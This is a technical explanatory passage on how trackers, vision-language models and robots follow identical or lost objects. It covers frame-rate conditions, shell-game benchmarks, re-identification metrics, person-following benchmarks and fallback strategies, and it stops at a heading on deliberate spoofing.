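The target is visible 76% of the time in MOSEv2's evaluation videos, so a tracker that always output an empty mask would score only about 24. But when the target is visible, an empty mask and a mask on the wrong object both score zero, which is also a problem for anyone choosing a tracker for a robot. An empty mask would make the robot stop and look again, while a mask on the wrong object could make it bring the woman her son's cup.

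### From one frame to a whole minute

Even a tiny error rate per frame adds up. Suppose a tracker has a 0.1% chance of switching to another object in each frame and never switches back. If the chance in each frame is independent of the others, the probability that it still holds the target after one minute, or 1,800 frames, is

0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.17.

If a tracker has a 99.9% chance of staying on the right car in each frame, it would lose the car in about five out of six one-minute videos at 30 frames per second. To have a 99% chance of following the car for the full minute, it could switch to another object only about once in 180,000 frames.

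A tracker's errors aren't independent from frame to frame. If they were, filming at 60 frames a second would cut the chance of tracking the car for a full minute to 3%. In practice, the extra frames tend to help, because the car moves less between them. A tracker that handles one frame of an open road will almost certainly handle the next, which looks nearly the same. It is more likely to fail when a similar car passes, a lorry blocks the view or the picture blurs. A wrong mask stored in memory also makes further wrong masks more likely.

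Aktas, Markham and colleagues (2025) found this kind of clustering when they ran four trackers on 46 videos of fast-moving objects (*Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX*). In a video of a falling piece of rubber, all four missed the object in the same badly blurred frame, and one kept missing it for three more frames. DAM4SAM had the best average overlap with the target, but its overlap was zero on its worst video. The trackers mostly missed the object rather than switching to another one, but moments with little visual evidence are likely to cause both errors.

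The same average error rate can come from errors that are spread out or clustered. An error rate of 0.1% gives an average of 1.8 switches per minute. But if the tracker switched 18 times in one minute out of ten, as it jumped between cars in a traffic jam, the other 90% of minutes would have no switches. The taxi would then do far better than 17% on a quiet road and far worse in the jam. Similarly, a robustness of 94.4% could mean that a tracker briefly loses its target in every video, or that it loses it at the start of one video in eighteen and never recovers.

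It therefore makes more sense to measure the risk per encounter than per frame. If the tracker has a 10% chance of switching each time a similar car passes close by, it has a 90% chance of surviving one such encounter and a 59% chance of surviving five, whether they take a minute or an hour. (Someone who wants to shake off the taxi can also stage an encounter on purpose.)

A second tracker is less of a safeguard than it seems. Two trackers that each fail in 10% of encounters would both fail in only 1% if their errors were independent. But trackers built on the same network tend to have trouble with the same frames, so both could fail in close to 10% of encounters.

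One advantage of clustering is that the taxi can often detect when the risk is high. When the tracker's candidate masks begin to cover two different cars, the taxi can move closer or zoom in before the cars overlap in the image, and wait until they separate to store new views of the target.

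## Objects that look identical

A tracker following a silver car through traffic can usually distinguish it from other cars by some difference, even if it's only a dent. The three white cups came from the same box and look identical. If the woman's son slides them around the counter while the robot is on its way, the row looks exactly as it did before. The robot can then identify her cup only by having followed it from the spot where she pointed, so if it misses a swap, it can't work out which cup is hers by examining them afterwards.

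### How many frames the path needs

A camera records separate pictures, so the robot has to match each cup in one frame to a cup in the next. Liu and Lee (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, give a condition under which only one match is possible:

2d < Δ

Here d is the furthest any object moves between two frames, and Δ is the smallest distance between the centres of any two objects. Suppose the robot looks for the middle cup within a distance d of the cup's last position. The middle cup must be in that circle. Another cup could be in it too only if the two cups were within 2d of each other, and the condition rules that out.

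Suppose the cups stay at least 20 cm apart and the son moves them at up to 60 cm a second. At f frames a second, a cup moves at most 60/f cm between frames, so the condition becomes

2 × 60/f < 20, which means f > 6.

At exactly 6 frames a second, a cup can move 10 cm between frames, half the gap between cups. If a ring of identical cups on a turntable moved that far each frame, the pictures would fit a clockwise or an anticlockwise turn equally well. Wagon wheels on film seem to turn backwards for much the same reason.

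An ordinary camera at 30 frames a second is fast enough for these cups. Cups that touch need a higher frame rate than cups that are well apart. If touching cups are each 8 cm wide, their centres are 8 cm apart, and the robot needs more than 15 frames a second. But many VLMs process only one or two frames a second, regardless of the camera's frame rate. At one frame a second, cups 20 cm apart would have to move at less than 10 cm a second.

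The condition also assumes the robot can find every cup in every frame. If the son's arm covers two cups while he swaps them, the robot's record of their paths has a gap, and a faster camera doesn't help.

### The shell game as a test

Liu and Lee built VET-Bench, released in March 2026, to test whether VLMs can follow such a path. It has 100 computer-generated videos of about 12 seconds each. In half, one of three identical cups lifts to show a ball and comes down again, and then cups swap places five times. In the other half, the queen of hearts turns face down and changes places with two other cards. No single frame from the shuffle shows where the target is or which objects are swapping. The model has to say whether the target ends up on the left, in the middle or on the right, so guessing scores 33%.

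Liu and Lee tested 16 VLMs, and all of them scored close to that. Gemini-3-Pro got 34% on the cups.

Gemini-3-Pro had seemed much better at this on the Perception Test, an older collection of real videos that includes 189 cup games. It scored 80% there. Liu and Lee found that some clips gave away the answer because the cups looked different, the cups were transparent, or someone lifted them before the recording ended. After they removed those clips, 107 remained, and Gemini-3-Pro's score fell to 36%. On the 65 clips with exactly three cups and at least one swap, it scored 31%.

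Liu and Lee also varied the number of swaps. With no swaps, most models were almost perfect, since the opening frames show the answer. A single swap reduced accuracy sharply, and with a few more it fell to chance. Using only two cups didn't help, although the answer then depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

Some of the wrong answers only named a position. Others described the shuffle vaguely and then asserted that the cups had returned to where they started. The Gemini 3 models wrote out a list of swaps and followed the ball through it correctly, but the list didn't match the video. They listed swaps even for videos that had none. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the *start* of those videos, the same models were nearly always right.

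Sampling may have contributed to the failures. Liu and Lee made each swap last two seconds so that a model sampling one frame a second would get two frames per swap, which they considered the minimum. That rate doesn't quite meet their own condition, because if two cups circle each other at a steady speed, each is equally far from both starting places after one second. Two frames a second would be enough for that movement.

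### Reading the swaps and remembering them

A model can fail the shell game because it misreads the swaps or because it loses track of the ball. Cohen and Mooney's *MET-Bench* (2025) mostly removes the first problem by showing each swap as an easy-to-read still image. GPT-4o, an older model, identified every swap correctly when asked about each image separately. When it had to follow a ball through ten swaps, it scored 36.6%, even when asked to think step by step. When it first wrote each image down as text, such as "1 swap 3", and then worked from the text, it scored 98.2%.

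The newer reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus both scored 100% on the images without the extra step. But Liu and Lee found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored near chance on VET-Bench, where it has to detect the swaps from motion. So its difficulty was seeing which cups had moved. GPT-4o had a different problem, because it could see the swaps but didn't use them.

Cohen and Mooney also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, by rewarding correct answers. Training on text raised its text score from 37.6% to 92.2% but left it at chance on images. Training on images raised the image score to 90.4% and barely changed the text score. The model evidently learned to keep count only in the format it was trained on.

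Liu and Lee got around both difficulties with Molmo2, a VLM that already had some skill at tracking. If someone asks Molmo2 to track an object, it can write the object's coordinates for every half second of video. If someone asks where the queen ends up, it just says "left" and is usually wrong. Liu and Lee fine-tuned it to write the coordinates first and then answer. They used only 300 made-up text examples, with no video at all, and trained the model on the final answer and not on the coordinates, so that its tracking would stay intact. Training took three minutes on one GPU, and accuracy rose from about chance to 91%. In the remaining errors, the written path tends to jump from one cup to an identical one, which is a swap in the model's own record. (Rewarding a model for accurate paths is a more general training method.)

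### What the theorem rules out

A model that sees every movement must still combine the movements in the right order. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right moves it to the right. The same swaps in the opposite order move it to the middle.

Liu and Lee prove that this problem is *NC1-complete* for any fixed number of identical objects from five upwards. In their version, the task is to decide whether every object finishes where it started, and the continuity condition holds throughout. NC1 is a class of problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a reasonable number of gates and a *depth* that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output.

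Tracking is in NC1 because a circuit can combine movements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. One minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,799 steps from frame to frame, which take 11 rounds of combining, and a video twice as long takes one more round.

"Complete" means that tracking is also at least as hard as any other problem in NC1. To show this, Liu and Lee start from a problem already known to be NC1-complete, which is to decide whether a list of swaps between neighbours in a row of five objects returns every object to its starting place. They turn any such list into a video in which, for each swap, one object passes above the row and the other below it, far enough apart to satisfy the condition. Any program that can track the five objects can therefore solve the original problem.

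VLMs are built on *transformers*, networks with a fixed number of layers. Earlier work had shown that a constant-depth circuit can imitate a transformer that answers without intermediate steps, if the circuit's gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. The problems that such circuits can solve make up the class TC0, which lies inside NC1. Most researchers believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0. If so, no NC1-complete problem is in TC0, and a transformer that answers without intermediate steps cannot track five identical objects through videos of every length.

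That conjecture was still unproved in June 2026, when *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) described the lower bounds it would require as a central open problem. No title in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October 2026 list of results by an OpenAI model, mentions the conjecture. The theorem also assumes a particular mathematical model of a transformer. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) notes that such limits change with assumptions about numerical precision, the type of attention and whether the model may write out its reasoning.

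Writing out the reasoning makes the biggest difference here. Each word the model writes becomes part of its input, and the next word requires another pass through all the layers, so the longer the model reasons, the more steps it can carry out in sequence. It can write down where the ball is after each swap, and then it only has to apply one swap at a time. The theorem therefore doesn't limit models that reason in steps, or systems that leave the tracking to another program.

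It also doesn't explain the failures on VET-Bench, whose videos have three objects. With two objects the problem is in TC0, and Liu and Lee accept that there may be shortcuts for any number below five. The failures at three objects look more like a problem of learning. Liu and Lee trained a small VLM on 500 cup videos, using only the correct final position as the label, and after 60 passes through the data its accuracy was still at chance. The final position is hard to learn from because changing a single swap can change it, so no small part of the video predicts the answer.

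If the objects look different, a model can compare the first frame with the last and ignore the frames in between. Liu and Lee place this version of the problem in AC0, a still smaller class. A sticker on the woman's cup would turn the robot's task into this easier version.

People are good at the shell game without writing anything down. Liu and Lee suggest that eye movements take the place of written notes by updating our record of the scene as we go. Eye movements can't be the whole explanation, since the students in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment followed identical plus signs while keeping their eyes on a central square.

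### GPT-6.1 solves it

By October 2026, the claim that VLMs can't play the shell game was out of date. *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on VET-Bench and on the 107 real cup games that Liu and Lee selected. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | VET-Bench cups | VET-Bench cards | Real cup games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 | 100 | 100 | 92.5 |
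| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 96 | 68.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 34 | 40 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32 | 38 | 35.5 |
| Liu and Lee's version of Molmo2 | 92 | 90 | 32.7 |

Open models from eight families, some with hundreds of billions of parameters, scored between 22% and 40% on VET-Bench. Too few frames can't be the main reason for the low scores, because the Qwen3-VL models saw eight frames a second. Letting the 8B and 32B versions reason at length before answering didn't help.

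GPT-6.1 might have seen the published videos during training, so Yang and colleagues made 56 new card videos and didn't release them. GPT-6.1 got all 56 right. They also flipped the real cup games left to right, and its accuracy hardly changed (91.3%, compared with 92.2% on the originals). Both GPT models reason before they answer, so their success doesn't conflict with the theorem. GPT-6.1 used only about 125 reasoning tokens per real game on average, compared with 2,740 for GPT-5.5.

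Liu and Lee's version of Molmo2 fell back to chance on the real games, but poor tracking may not be the only cause. In the real games, the correct answer is the cup's position from the point of view of the person moving the cups, who usually faces the camera. A model that answers "left" based on the cup's last coordinate would then name the wrong side even if it had followed the correct cup.

### Identify first, then follow

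For models that can't do this unaided, Yang and colleagues built a system called Track, Then Bind. Its main idea is to ask the VLM which object is the target only at an *evidence moment*, when the video shows the answer. For a card, that is while it lies face up, and for a ball, just as a cup covers it. Take a video in which someone hides a lime under the middle one of three matching mugs and shuffles them:

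1. The VLM reads the question and lists the objects that matter, here the lime and the mugs. It then draws boxes around them in a few frames.
2. SAM 2.1, the tracker with the seven-slot memory, follows every mug through the whole video, and the program gives each track a number.
3. The program looks for the moment when the lime disappears and cuts out three seconds around it. If it can't find that moment, it keeps the whole video.
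4. The VLM sees this clip with the numbers drawn on it and has to say which mug the lime is under right after it disappears. It answers "2", which binds the target to track 2.
5. The program writes down, in words, that the lime is under mug 2 and how the numbered mugs stand at the end. The VLM answers from this text alone, without the video.

The VLM never has to follow the shuffle. The system, using Qwen3-VL without training, scored 100% on both halves of VET-Bench.

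Yang and colleagues then changed parts of the procedure while keeping the same tracks. These are the results for the smaller version of Qwen3-VL, with 8 billion parameters:

| Procedure | Cups | Cards | Real cup games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 100 | 100 | 51.4 |
| Whole video instead of the short clip | 100 | 100 | 53.3 |
| Whole video, and the VLM has to say where the target is at the end | 28 | 36 | 38.3 |
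| Numbered tracks drawn on the video, original question, no binding | 44 | 40 | 32.7 |
| Full system, but the VLM sees the video again before its final answer | 38 | 72 | 46.7 |

The second and third rows differ only in which moment the question is about, and on the cups that difference alone separates a perfect score from guessing. Even with a number on every cup, the model couldn't reliably identify where the target had gone.

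In the last row, the VLM gets the video as well as the correct written facts. Its accuracy on the cups drops from 100% to 38% because it relies on its own reading of the shuffle instead of the written facts. The 32-billion-parameter version drops to 76%. On the real games, the loss is only four or five videos out of 107. A robot designer might well add the latest footage as a seemingly harmless double check, which can lead a model that can't follow the shuffle to override a correct binding.

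The tracker still has to follow the path, and in an early version it often failed. On the practice card videos, the small model got all 56 right when SAM 2.1 ran at 30 frames a second but only 21 at 10, even though 10 is well above the rate the continuity condition requires for a two-second swap. The condition guarantees that the frames contain enough information to match the cards, but SAM 2.1 also matches by appearance, which doesn't help tell identical cards apart.

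### Where the system makes things worse

On real cup games, the system helps weak models and harms strong ones.

| Model | Answering directly | With Track, Then Bind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 35.5% | 52.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 36.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 92.5% | 71.0% |

GPT-6.1 made 8 mistakes on its own and 31 with the system. In 26 of the 31, the correct answer didn't match the track that the system had bound to the target. The final answer comes only from the recorded tracks, so GPT-6.1 had no way to correct a bad track, although it could have solved most of these games by watching them.

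Yang and colleagues examined the small Qwen model's 52 mistakes, of which 38 came from binding or tracking. Sometimes the VLM had chosen the wrong cup at the start (misbinding). In other cases the tracker had lost one of the *other* cups, often when hands crossed in front of them, so the count from the left came out wrong. The target's track did not move to another cup in any of the 38. The objects people hide in these games are small, and the program could identify the moment of hiding in only about a fifth of the videos. Another 7 mistakes came from the program misjudging which way the person was facing.

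The tracks can still help GPT-6.1 with other questions. On TOC-Bench, where most questions are about when and how often objects disappear and return, a written timeline made from the tracks raised its score from 52.5% to 57.7%. The model's input in that test also included the video.

The current system would be too slow for a robot. With the small model, it takes nearly two minutes to answer a question about a 12-second cup video, and tracking takes up most of that time. It also needs the whole video before it starts, whereas the robot in the kitchen has to identify the woman's cup while her son is still moving the cups.

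## Recognising the object after losing sight of it

Suppose the silver car turns a corner, and by the time the taxi gets there, nine cars are on the road ahead. The taxi couldn't track the silver car while it was out of sight, so it has to use the car's appearance and likely position to work out which of the nine it is, if any. This is a re-identification problem. Most research on such problems concerns people, because the main use has been in surveillance networks, where someone walks out of one camera's view and into another's.

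### From a picture to a match

A re-identification system usually works in four steps:

1. A detector finds every person in the camera image and cuts each one out.
2. A neural network turns each cut-out into a vector, called an *embedding*. Engineers train the network so that pictures of the same person get vectors close together and pictures of different people get vectors far apart.
3. The program compares the vector of the person it is looking for (the *query*) with the vector of every candidate (the *gallery*), and ranks the candidates from nearest to furthest.
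4. If the nearest candidate is closer than some threshold, the program reports a match. Otherwise it reports that the target isn't there.

Most published scores cover only the third step. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Person Re-ID in 2025*, defines the two standard ones. *Rank-1* is the percentage of queries for which the top candidate is the right person. *Mean average precision* (mAP) also takes account of how high the person's other pictures come. Suppose the gallery holds three pictures of the target, and the program ranks them first, fourth and tenth. At each of those ranks, take the share of candidates so far that are correct, and average the three shares:

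(1/1 + 2/4 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.6

The mAP is the average of this figure over all queries, usually written as a percentage. The same query is a complete success under Rank-1.

Scores on the best-known collections are high. Market-1501 has 32,668 pictures of 1,501 people, taken by six cameras on a university campus. *Thinking Before Matching* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a best result of 93.0 mAP and 96.8% Rank-1 on it. MSMT17 is harder, with 4,101 people and 15 cameras, indoors and outdoors, in different weather. *Generalizable Object Re-Identification via Visual In-Context Prompting* (Huang and Liu, 2025) reports 75.3 mAP and 89.2% Rank-1 on MSMT17, higher than any result for it in *Thinking Before Matching*.

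Huang and Liu's system also reached 81.2 mAP and 97.1% Rank-1 on VeRi-776, a collection of about 50,000 pictures of 776 vehicles. The gap between those scores matters in the taxi example because the system nearly always ranks a picture of the right car first, but ranks some other pictures of the same car, probably from different angles, below pictures of other cars.

### New cameras and new clothes

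A network that scores well on one of these collections has usually trained on pictures from the same cameras. A robot in an unfamiliar building doesn't have that advantage. Balasubramanian ran 11 models on nine collections to see how well they transfer. The table gives the mAP of three of those models on six of the collections.

| Collection | OSNet | CLIP-ReID | SigLIP2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
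| Market-1501 (campus) | 83.6 | 50.6 | 5.7 |
| MSMT17 (indoors and outdoors) | 3.4 | 66.2 | 5.6 |
| DukeMTMC-reID (campus) | 19.6 | 58.3 | 9.1 |
| GRID (underground station) | 21.9 | 38.6 | 4.6 |
| LasT (varied scenes) | 2.7 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| CelebReID (press and street photos) | 3.1 | 7.9 | 14.2 |

CLIP-ReID was trained on MSMT17. It works fairly well on images from other surveillance cameras but badly on everything else. The paper lists the same training set for OSNet, a much smaller network, but OSNet's scores look like those of a network trained on Market-1501, and it is close to useless on any other dataset. SigLIP2 is a general model trained to match web pictures with text, not to re-identify people or objects. It does best on the celebrities, but Balasubramanian thinks its web training data probably included them.

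A network trained to recognise people can learn a camera's lighting, background and angle along with the people in front of it. *Domain Generalization for Person Re-identification* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to fix this. One common remedy adjusts the features of each picture separately, which removes differences in colour and texture between cameras but can also remove details that distinguish one person from another, such as the exact shade of a coat.

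Clothes are a bigger problem, since they make up most of what a distant camera records of a person. Zhang and colleagues' system scores 92.5 mAP on Market-1501 but 46.2 on PRCC, where people change clothes between pictures. Scores also vary a lot between clothes-changing tests. *VLM-as-a-Judge for Person Re-Identification* (Dominguez-Dager, Cazorla and Lepetit, 2026) reports that SapiensID, a leading system, scores 72.6 mAP on PRCC but 17.8 on LTCC, a similar collection. Its rival DIFFER scores lower on PRCC (64.7) but higher on LTCC (31.6).

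Dominguez-Dager and colleagues combined two person re-identification models, SapiensID and DIFFER, with a vision-language model (VLM). They tested the system on CHIRLA, a set of recordings of 22 people in an office over seven months. SapiensID alone ranked the right person first for 61% to 66% of queries within a recording session, but for only 36% to 43% across different days, when people had changed clothes. The combined system uses the VLM to choose whenever SapiensID and DIFFER disagree about the top candidate. Letting the VLM choose from up to 16 candidates raised the average share of queries with the right person ranked first (Rank-1) from 51.4% to 64.4%.

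The VLM was rather fragile, though. In one test, adding a sentence that stated which picture was the query raised Rank-1 by 8.5 points. Reordering the candidates changed the VLM's first choice for 18% to 31% of the queries it handled. In one failure, it treated long hair as a sign that someone was female and moved the correct pictures from near the top of the list to near the bottom.

### Cups, forks and other ordinary objects

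Few researchers have trained networks to tell one cup from another, and training a new one for every kind of household object would be expensive. Huang and Liu avoid this by giving their system 64 pairs of example photos, each labelled "same object" or "different objects". A language model processes the pairs and produces extra inputs that steer a vision model towards details that matter for that kind of object, such as stitching or the position of a logo. Neither model needs retraining for the new category.

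Huang and Liu tested the system on ShopID10K, a collection of about 10,000 objects in 34 everyday categories. The pictures come from Amazon reviews, and all of one reviewer's pictures of a product were treated as showing the same object. On categories new to it, the system scored 58.5 mAP and 68.4% Rank-1. The same kind of vision model without the extra inputs scored 34.1 and 45.7%, and a network trained on every category scored 62.6 and 71.2%. One reviewer's pictures often share a room and a camera, so the background may have helped.

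A household robot can deliberately use the background to recognise an object, because it has seen where things stand. *REMIND* (Diaz-Pereda, Rodriguez-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives each object in a room an identity and tries to recover those identities when the robot returns. The system uses ordinary camera images, without depth measurements or knowledge of the robot's position. For each object, it stores vectors for the whole object, its parts and the area around it, and records which objects tend to appear near each other.

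When the robot returns, REMIND first identifies the objects it can recognise clearly, then uses them as landmarks for the doubtful ones. It assigns identities to all the forks together, so that two forks can't both be labelled fork 3, and it can also treat any fork as a new object. If the evidence is ambiguous, it gives the object a temporary label until later frames resolve the ambiguity.

Diaz-Pereda and colleagues recorded a test video of just over two minutes. The camera leaves a room, passes through a more cluttered one and then a poorly lit stretch, and comes back. Along the way it passes several similar laptops, remote controls, forks and scissors. Their main score, IDF1, combines the share of sightings that get the right identity with the share of the program's labels that are right. With perfect outlines of every object, REMIND scored 90.4% and DAM4SAM, the tracker with a separate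 memory for distractors, scored 70.5%. With a real detector, the scores were 75.5% and 64.5%.

In the test with a real detector, REMIND recovered an object's identity in 79% of reappearances, but it had the right identity in the first frame in only 44%. A robot that looks a moment longer before reaching will therefore make fewer mistakes.

Much of REMIND's advantage comes from using neighbouring objects. Without them, its score on this video fell by 20.6 points. The drop was only 2.1 points on ScanNet++, a large public collection whose recordings mostly stay in one room. With a real detector, a simpler tracker called MASA narrowly beat REMIND on the full collection (50.6% to 48.1%).

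Neighbouring objects are good evidence of identity only if objects stay where they were, as REMIND's design assumes. If the woman's son rearranges the three white cups while the robot is charging, the kettle will count as evidence for whichever cup now stands beside it. Diaz-Pereda and colleagues also designed REMIND to favour matching an object to a plausible old identity over assigning it a new one. That helps it recover more objects, but if the woman's cup is in the dishwasher and her son's is on the counter, the robot may mistake his cup for hers.

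### Why ranking is the wrong test

Rank-1, mAP and the CHIRLA results above all depend on the target being somewhere in the gallery. A program that always outputs its nearest candidate, however poor the match, can get a perfect score on such a test. But a robot looking for someone who has left the building needs the fourth step, the threshold, and a perfect ranking doesn't guarantee that a good threshold exists.

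Suppose that in good light the target's picture is at distance 0.3 from the query and the nearest stranger's picture is at 0.5. In poor light, the distances are 0.6 for the target and 0.7 for the nearest stranger. The program ranks the target first both times, so its Rank-1 accuracy is 100%. But any threshold that accepts the target in poor light must be above 0.6, so it also accepts the stranger in good light. If the target leaves while the light is good, the robot will follow that stranger.

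Counting correct answers over pairs of pictures is no better. Zhang and colleagues trained a VLM to decide whether two pictures show the same person. In randomly chosen pairs, 99.83% show different people, and the model they trained on such pairs learned to answer "no" every time. It would be right on almost every random pair but never find anybody. They solved this by training on 14,300 samples that were hard for an ordinary re-identification network, though they still scored the finished system by Rank-1 and mAP.

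For an agent, the useful numbers are the *hit rate*, which is how often it accepts the target when the target is there, and the *false-match rate*, which is how often it accepts a candidate who is someone else. A hit rate of 95% and a false-match rate of 1% sound good. But suppose the robot has lost its person in a station with 200 candidates, one of whom is the target. On average it will produce

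1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true matches and 199 × 0.01 = 1.99 false ones.

On average, only 0.95 of the 2.94 matches are right, or about one in three. If the target has already left the station, the robot still gets two false matches on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

The robot can get more than one in three matches right by taking only the closest match, since the target will often match more closely than any other object. This doesn't help when the target has gone, because the closest match is then a different object. For 19 out of 20 matches to be right at the same hit rate, the false-match rate would have to fall to about 0.025%, or one in 4,000 other objects.

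A false-match rate is also an average over easy and hard cases. In a hospital, the system might reject nearly every visitor but accept half of the nurses in the same blue uniform. For the three white cups, the false-match rate equals the hit rate, so a match gives the robot no information about which cup is the woman's.

### Location, timing and motion

The robot can improve its odds with the same network by considering fewer candidates. Someone who walks at 1.4 metres a second and was last seen t seconds ago must be within 1.4 × t metres of that spot. The table shows how much this helps in an open hall with one other person per 20 square metres, using the same hit rate and false-match rate as before.

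| Time since last sighting | Greatest distance | Other people within it | Matches that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 seconds | 2.8 m | 1 | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 14 m | 31 | 76% |
| 30 seconds | 42 m | 277 | 26% |

The number of candidates grows with the square of the time, so the same match is far less reliable after half a minute than after two seconds. Walls slow this growth, since a person in a corridor can only have gone one of two ways. The taxi at the corner also has a limited number of candidates. If there are nine cars ahead and the silver car is one of them, about 92% of matches would be right, unless another of the nine is the same model.

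The target's direction of travel also helps. Suppose the person was heading for the exit, and that people in this situation keep going the same way 80% of the time. Only 20% of the others in the hall are on that side. If the robot searches only there after 10 seconds, the expected number of false matches falls from 0.31 to 0.06, and about 93% of its matches are right. But one time in five, the person has turned back and the robot is searching the wrong side. Giving candidates near the exit more weight is usually safer than ignoring everyone else.

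### A robot's movements decide what it sees

A robot that picks the wrong person turns to follow them and may lose sight of the right one. A surveillance system can correct the same error from a later picture, because its cameras keep recording the same scene.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking*, express this dependence as a formula. Let g be the position the target is about to reach and p the position the robot is about to reach, both measured from where the robot is now. Let ψ be the angle through which it turns. As seen from the robot afterwards, the target is at

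q = R(−ψ)(g − p)

where R(−ψ) is a rotation by the same angle in the opposite direction. Suppose the target is about to be 3 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, and the robot drives half a metre forward. If it also turns 20° to the left, the target ends up within 2° of the centre of its view. If it turns 20° to the right, after somebody else, the target is 42° off to the left. A camera that covers 30° on each side can no longer see the target, so the robot has nobody better to compare the wrong person with. (An attacker can exploit the same loop to pull a drone towards a target.)

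The formula needs a prediction of where the target will go, and a single best guess can mislead the robot. If a person may turn left or right at a junction, the average of the two routes leads into the wall between them. Zhang and colleagues therefore have their model predict several possible routes, with a range of distances the person might cover along each. The robot uses this forecast when choosing its next movement.

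### EVT-Bench

Researchers compare person-following robots on EVT-Bench, a simulation with 804 scenes and 100 human avatars. The robot gets a description of a person, such as someone in a red and yellow superhero suit, and has to follow that person using only its cameras. The benchmark has three test sets of 1,405 episodes each. In the *single-target* set, the robot only has to follow. In the *distracted* set, it has to use the description to tell the target from other people. In the *ambiguous* set, the people are hard to tell apart.

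An episode is a success if the robot ends it facing the target from 1 to 3 metres away. *TrackVLA++* (2025) describes a VLA that works out where the target is before it moves. At each step the model outputs one symbol for the target's direction and distance, or the symbol "invalid" if the target is hidden or out of view. It also keeps a memory M of the target's appearance, which it updates with the latest view f:

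M_new = (1 − w) × M_old + w × f, where w = C / (C_average + C)

C is the model's confidence about the target's position, and C_average is its average confidence so far. An "invalid" output sets C to 0, so w is 0 and the memory does not change until the model finds the target again. This keeps pillars and empty corridors out of the memory.

The formula gives much less protection against a confident mistake. When C is at its usual level, w is 0.5, so each step replaces half of the memory. If the robot confidently switches to a stranger, only 3% of the old memory is left after five steps, which take about a second. (A tracker's template can drift in much the same way while the target is still in view.)

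*ReferTrack* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) has the model explicitly choose a person before it plans a path. A detector draws a numbered box around every pedestrian, and the model outputs one of the numbers or "NO_EXIST". It also gets a queue of the boxes it chose recently, which shows how the target has been moving. During training, Ye and colleagues sometimes put a wrong box in the queue so that the model would learn to cope with its own past errors. They also showed it composite pictures of two or three people and asked for someone who wasn't there, so that "NO_EXIST" was sometimes the right answer.

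The table gives success rates as of July 2026. TrackVLA is the predecessor of TrackVLA++, and CoMaTrack was trained by competing against opponents that adapted to it.

| System | Cameras | Single-target | Distracted | Ambiguous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrackVLA | 1 | 85.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| TrackVLA++ | 1 | 86.0% | 66.5% | 51.2% |
| TrackVLA++ | 4 | 90.9% | 74.0% | 55.9% |
| CoMaTrack | 3 or 4 | 92.1% | 74.2% | 57.5% |
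| ReferTrack | 1 | 89.4% | 73.3% | 74.1% |

With one camera, ReferTrack roughly matches the systems with several cameras on the distracted set and does much better than them on the ambiguous one. On the distracted set, 7.6% of its episodes ended in a collision, more than for TrackVLA++ with one camera (4.7%) or four (3.5%). On the ambiguous set, 7.7% did, about half the rate for TrackVLA++ with one camera (15.9%).

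To find what limited ReferTrack, Ye and colleagues built a version that received the target's true box instead of choosing one. Success on the distracted set rose from 73.3% to 81.5%. A controller with complete knowledge of the simulation reached 85.1%, so most of ReferTrack's shortfall comes from identifying the right person and relatively little from planning the route. Removing both the choice of a number and the queue of boxes lowered success to 55.7%.

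None of these scores distinguishes a robot that lost its target from one that followed somebody else. A robot can spend half an episode following a stranger and still be scored as a success if it gets back to the target in time. Because the instruction is a description, the robot can end up following anyone who fits it instead of the particular person who was meant. ReferTrack's history covers a fixed number of recent frames. If the target stays out of view for longer than that, the model has only the instruction to identify the target by, and a second person in a red and yellow suit matches it equally well.

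### What to do when the target is gone

TrackVLA++ and ReferTrack can both detect that the target is out of view, but they still output a path, as they do at every step. Where that path leads depends on their training examples. ReferTrack's came from a controller that always had the target's position and took the shortest route to it, even when the target was out of sight. Ye and colleagues also left out episodes in which the controller lost the target for a long time. A robot can learn from these examples to head confidently towards a person it can't see, but it will learn little about how to search for one.

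An engineer can instead program the robot's options explicitly, the simplest of which is to wait. If the person has just walked behind a pillar, the robot can keep its camera on the far side of the pillar and leave its stored picture of them unchanged. Very few other people could be mistaken for the target at that point, so a match is probably right. After a few seconds, more people could be, and the robot has gained nothing by waiting.

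If the person went through a doorway, the robot will have to search, because it can't see into the next room. It should start where the person's last known path leads. Every room it enters adds strangers it could mistake for the person, so it should require stronger evidence the longer it searches. It can still approach a doubtful match for a better look, since that takes a few seconds and is easy to undo. It needs a much better match before it starts following whoever it has found.

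The agent can also ask. If it needs to be 90% sure of its best guess, as in the cup example, it should carry on after a two-second gap in the open hall but ask after a ten-second one. A robot that follows its owner can call out and ask them to raise a hand, which a stranger in a similar coat is unlikely to do. The driver of the silver car won't cooperate like that, so the taxi has to ask its passenger which of the nine cars to follow.

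When nobody can answer and a mistake would be serious, the robot should stop. A hospital robot carrying one patient's medicine shouldn't deliver it to whoever on the ward looks most like that patient. Stopping has to be safe, so a driverless taxi should pull over first. The robot should then report that it can't find the target, and when and where it last saw them, because whoever takes over the search needs to know how far the person could have gone.

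## Deliberate swaps and spoofs

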